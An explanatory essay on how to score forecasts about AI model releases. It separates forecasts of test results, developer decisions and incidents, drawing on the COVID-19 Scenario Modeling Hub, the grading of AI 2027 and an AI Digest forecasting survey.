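| Publish a forecast for each response | It helps the developer decide and stays valid afterwards | Only one of the forecasts will ever face an outcome |

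For the invented release, the forecaster could publish the third kind and give the developer the technical details privately. An insurer would still want a single number. If the developer restricts 75% of flagged models, that number is

0.75 × 4.3% + 0.25 × 20.3% = 8.3%.

If the forecaster expects publication to raise the 75% to 90%, the right figure to publish is 5.9%, with a note that the figure already includes this effect. Without the note, a reader might adjust for the developer's reaction a second time.

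A forecaster who wants a record that couldn't have affected the developer's decision can leave a sealed copy of the forecast with someone else until the developer has decided. This also lets others check a private forecast later.

### Scoring each step

Suppose that the test flags the model, the developer restricts it, and no incident follows. In March, the forecaster had assigned each of these events a probability in the tree. The table also shows the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. A score closer to zero is better.

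| Step | Forecast | Result | Squared error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test flags the model | 0.24 | Yes | 0.58 | −1.43 |
| The developer restricts a flagged model | 0.75 | Yes | 0.06 | −0.29 |
| An incident follows a flag and restriction | 0.043 | No | 0.002 | −0.04 |

In March, the forecaster gave an overall 3.9% chance of an incident, which gets a squared error of 0.0015. This excellent score reveals very little, because a second forecaster might also have said about 4%, believing that the model was harmless and the developer would ignore any flag. If that forecaster gave 10% to a flag and 30% to restriction after one, the squared errors for those steps are 0.81 and 0.49. Scoring the steps separately shows that the second forecaster was wrong about both the test result and the developer's response.

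The logarithmic scores add up to −1.76, which is the score for giving the whole sequence a 17% chance. Squared errors don't combine this way, but people often find them easier to interpret, and they don't become infinite when a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens.

The 0.58 doesn't prove a mistake, because only a run of forecasts can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If developers restrict 75% of flagged models, it takes about 23 flagged models, on average, for the results to favour a forecast of 75% over one of 50% by 20 to 1. For incidents, it takes about 130 restricted releases to favour a correct forecast of 4.3% over a mistaken 10% by the same margin. Forecasters can therefore build a track record on developers' decisions long before they can on serious incidents.

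### The branch that nobody took

The forecast of 20.3% for a broad release after a flag remains unscored, as it would on Metaculus. As *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out, experts neither gain nor lose money in a cancelled market. A forecaster who is sure that the developer will restrict the model can therefore put the risk of a broad release at 90% without penalty.

An exaggerated forecast may even prevent the broad release that would test it. If the developer has a 25% chance of releasing broadly, saying 90% instead of 20.3% adds 0.12 to the forecaster's expected squared error. That penalty disappears if the 90% frightens the developer into restricting the model. An honest forecaster can also expect a squared error of 0.16 after a broad release but only 0.04 after a restricted one, so forecasters scored this way can expect a better score when the developer restricts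 the model, whether or not that is the right decision.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes competition between forecasters as an alternative to making decisions by lottery. If each forecaster's score is measured relative to a rival's, neither gains by steering the developer towards the plan whose outcome is easier to forecast, because doing so helps both equally. However, there is still no outcome for the plan the developer doesn't choose.

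Another approach is to reward the forecaster for good outcomes. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) observes that a scoring method can encourage favourable outcomes as well as accuracy. Boeken and colleagues score the forecaster on how well things turned out, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to offset the loss from a worse decision. To set the bonus, the developer has to know roughly how much its options differ in value. It must also count the benefits of a release in the score, or the forecaster will do best by always arguing for restriction.

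For a public track record, it seems simplest to mark the 20.3% as unscored and keep it visible. Readers can compare it with other forecasters' figures and with what happens if another developer releases a similar flagged model to everyone.

### What the COVID-19 hub did when its assumptions failed

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub had to evaluate projections after new variants had made many of their assumptions outdated. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths under four scenarios, 12 to 52 weeks ahead. In most rounds, the scenarios combined two uncertainties, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant.

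Howerton and colleagues judged the assumptions first. If one scenario assumed that 70% of people were vaccinated and another assumed 80%, they checked whether the true figure fell between the two. They could check 19 of the 28 pairs of assumptions. In 14 of those, the true figure fell between the two assumptions for most of the period, or the assumptions matched later estimates. They couldn't check assumptions about compliance with measures such as distancing because they had no good data on it.

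To test the models fairly, they then discarded every week after an unforeseen variant passed 50% of cases nationally, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario closest to what had happened, or two if they couldn't tell from the data which was closer. This left 31% of the combinations of scenario and week.

On this selection, the hub's combined projections were better than any single team's but still overconfident. Their 95% intervals contained the true number of cases 79% of the time, compared with 40% for the median team. Howerton and colleagues also found that the combined projections' errors for hospital admissions were 39% lower than those from assuming that nothing would change, and 41% higher than those of forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which could use newer data.

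In 18 of 42 comparisons, the scenarios closest to reality did not give the best projections, so the hub's projections were sometimes right even though their assumptions were wrong. The hub also identified only 24% of the periods when numbers were rising, which is when a warning matters most.

AI forecasters can copy this evaluation by checking what the developer did before checking what followed, and by comparing their forecasts with simple ones, such as a forecast that assumes last year's incident rate. Runge and colleagues add that scenario designers should choose assumptions that people will later be able to measure. For example, a scenario could assume that "the developer restricts access to vetted organisations" rather than that "the developer acts responsibly", which can't be measured.

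Discarding the period after a plan change is riskier for AI than for the hub, whose projections did not cause new variants to emerge. Developers change their plans because a model looks dangerous, so the releases that go ahead as planned are mostly the safer ones. The evaluation therefore has to compare releases that had the same test result.

Another method, suggested by Howerton and colleagues, is to rerun the models with the assumptions that turned out to be true. *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* argues that SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group, should have done this for projections of what would happen when England lifted its COVID-19 restrictions in July 2021. Using data on how much people actually moved around would have shown whether the models were wrong or only their assumptions about behaviour. According to the paper, one of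 whose authors was on the modelling team, SAGE never did so. The forecaster of an AI release could similarly enter the actual date, number of users and safeguards into the March model, but should leave everything else unchanged, because adjusting the risk figures after seeing the outcome can make almost any model fit.

### How AI forecasters graded themselves

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development with numerical predictions. In early 2026 it graded the predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress had been at about 65% of the predicted pace. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the project preferred to average by category first. It judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, although the race between companies was closer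 than in the scenario.

The story is harder to grade than the numbers. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster who had contributed to the original timelines, admits this but finds many similarities with real events. In the scenario, a leading company's model becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, and the company keeps a later model internal in January 2027. FutureSearch counts the restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a match for the second prediction. The model's hacking ability matches the scenario well, but Anthropic gave the model to dozens of partners and published its test results, so a strict grader could mark the second prediction wrong.

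In a survey, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with the survey's organisers.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
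| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to high | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | 65% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | 40% | Void |

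The forecasters did well on most benchmarks but badly underestimated revenue. On the three risk questions that resolved, the median forecasts had an average squared error of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, though. Some participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Those ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and 58% for revenue.

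Neither exercise scored errors about capability separately from errors about company decisions. The AI Futures Project grouped its numbers by subject, but this doesn't separate the two, because computing power depends heavily on company spending and a benchmark score becomes public only if somebody releases or reports it. Epoch AI discusses the issue more directly, and thinks some people forecast Cybench scores too low partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. The question about persuasion was void because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025, a plan change that had nothing to do with how persuasive its models were.

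Each risk question could easily have been split into one about the model's capability and one about the company's declaration. A 30% forecast that OpenAI would declare a high biological risk could mean a 60% chance that a model reached that level and a 50% chance that the company would then say so, or it could mean 35% and 86%. If both events happened, the squared errors on the capability and declaration questions would be 0.16 and 0.25 in the first case, and 0.42 and 0.02 in the second. An outside evaluator would have to settle the capability question, because a company may declare a high level only as a precaution.

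### When a warning deserves credit

Suppose the forecaster warns the invented developer after the flag, the developer restricts the release, and the six months pass without an incident. The warning may have prevented one, but the lack of an incident is weak evidence that it did.

According to the tree, restriction lowers the risk for a flagged model from 20.3% to 4.3%. If restriction never causes an incident that a broad release would have avoided, the chance that it prevented one, given that none occurred, is

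(0.203 − 0.043) / (1 − 0.043) ≈ 17%.

The developer might also have restricted the model without the warning. If the warning raised the chance of restriction from 75% to 90%, it caused one-sixth of the restrictions. The chance that the warning prevented an incident is therefore one-sixth of 17%, or just under 3%. The forecaster can't count each such warning as a prevented incident, although a hundred of them might well be worthwhile.

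The calculation also relies on the 20.3%, which nobody tested. Evidence about the danger has to come from somewhere else, such as a second test. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the model, the 17% rises to 24%. Records of attackers who tried to get access and failed would be stronger evidence, as would incidents involving a similar model that another company released to everyone. Evidence that the warning changed the decision could come from minutes of the meeting or a dated release plan that the developer changed after receiving the warning.

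Comparisons with other cases also help. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests looking at patients whose doctors didn't have an AI prediction, or who received treatment despite a predicted poor outcome. The equivalent for AI releases is a flagged model whose developer received no warning or ignored one. If the true risk after ignored warnings is 20.3%, there is about a 10% chance that ten such releases in a row will pass without an incident, and about a 1% chance for twenty. A forecaster with that record should lower the 20.3% estimate. Developers may be more likely to ignore warnings when they have good private reasons to doubt them, so the forecaster can fairly make some allowance for this, but should state its size beforehand.

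Forecasters could excuse any failed warning by claiming that it prevented the harm. To guard against this, they can record, when they issue the warning, which action would prevent the harm and what evidence would show that the danger was real. If the developer doesn't take that action, the forecasters have to accept the ordinary score. If the developer does take it, the forecasters score the steps that happened and report any credit for prevention separately, as a probability. They should also accept some blame if a reassuring forecast persuades a developer to go ahead and an incident follows.

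Epidemiologists have not settled how to give this credit either. Howerton and colleagues say that the hub gave an important warning about the Delta variant, even though it got the timing and size of the wave wrong, but they didn't measure how much its projections improved decisions. *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response* found no systematic assessments of whether modelling had helped in outbreaks, and mostly found reflections by the modellers themselves. It suggests that modellers and decision-makers should agree on criteria before the work starts, which a forecaster and a developer could do in an afternoon.

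### What to put in a forecast log

A log lets other people do this scoring without relying on the forecaster's memory. The invented release might have these entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and readers | Made and published on 5 March. The developer saw it the same day. |
| Plan assumed | Release to all subscribers on 1 June, as announced on 3 March |
| Forecast for the test | 24% chance of a flag |
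| Forecast for the response | 75% chance of restriction after a flag, 5% otherwise |
| Forecast for an incident after a flag | 4.3% if restricted, 20.3% if broad |
| Forecast for an incident without a flag | 1.3% if restricted, 2.5% if broad |
| Effect of publishing | None assumed in March. A warning after a flag would raise the chance of restriction to 90%. |
| Evidence used | The test's past error rates and the developer's earlier decisions |
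| Simple comparison | Developers hold back after two in three bad results |
| What happened | Flag in May, restriction before 1 June, no incident by 1 December |
| Squared errors | 0.58, 0.06 and 0.002 |
| Unscored | Broad release after a flag, and both forecasts without a flag |
| Claim of prevention | Just under 3%, using criteria written down with the warning in May |

The forecaster should add a new dated entry whenever a forecast changes, and leave the old one in place. The May warning, which put the chance of restriction at 90%, needs its own entry and shouldn't replace the 75% forecast from March, because the forecaster knew about the flag by May. Someone else should hold a copy of the log so that readers can check that it includes the forecasts that went badly.
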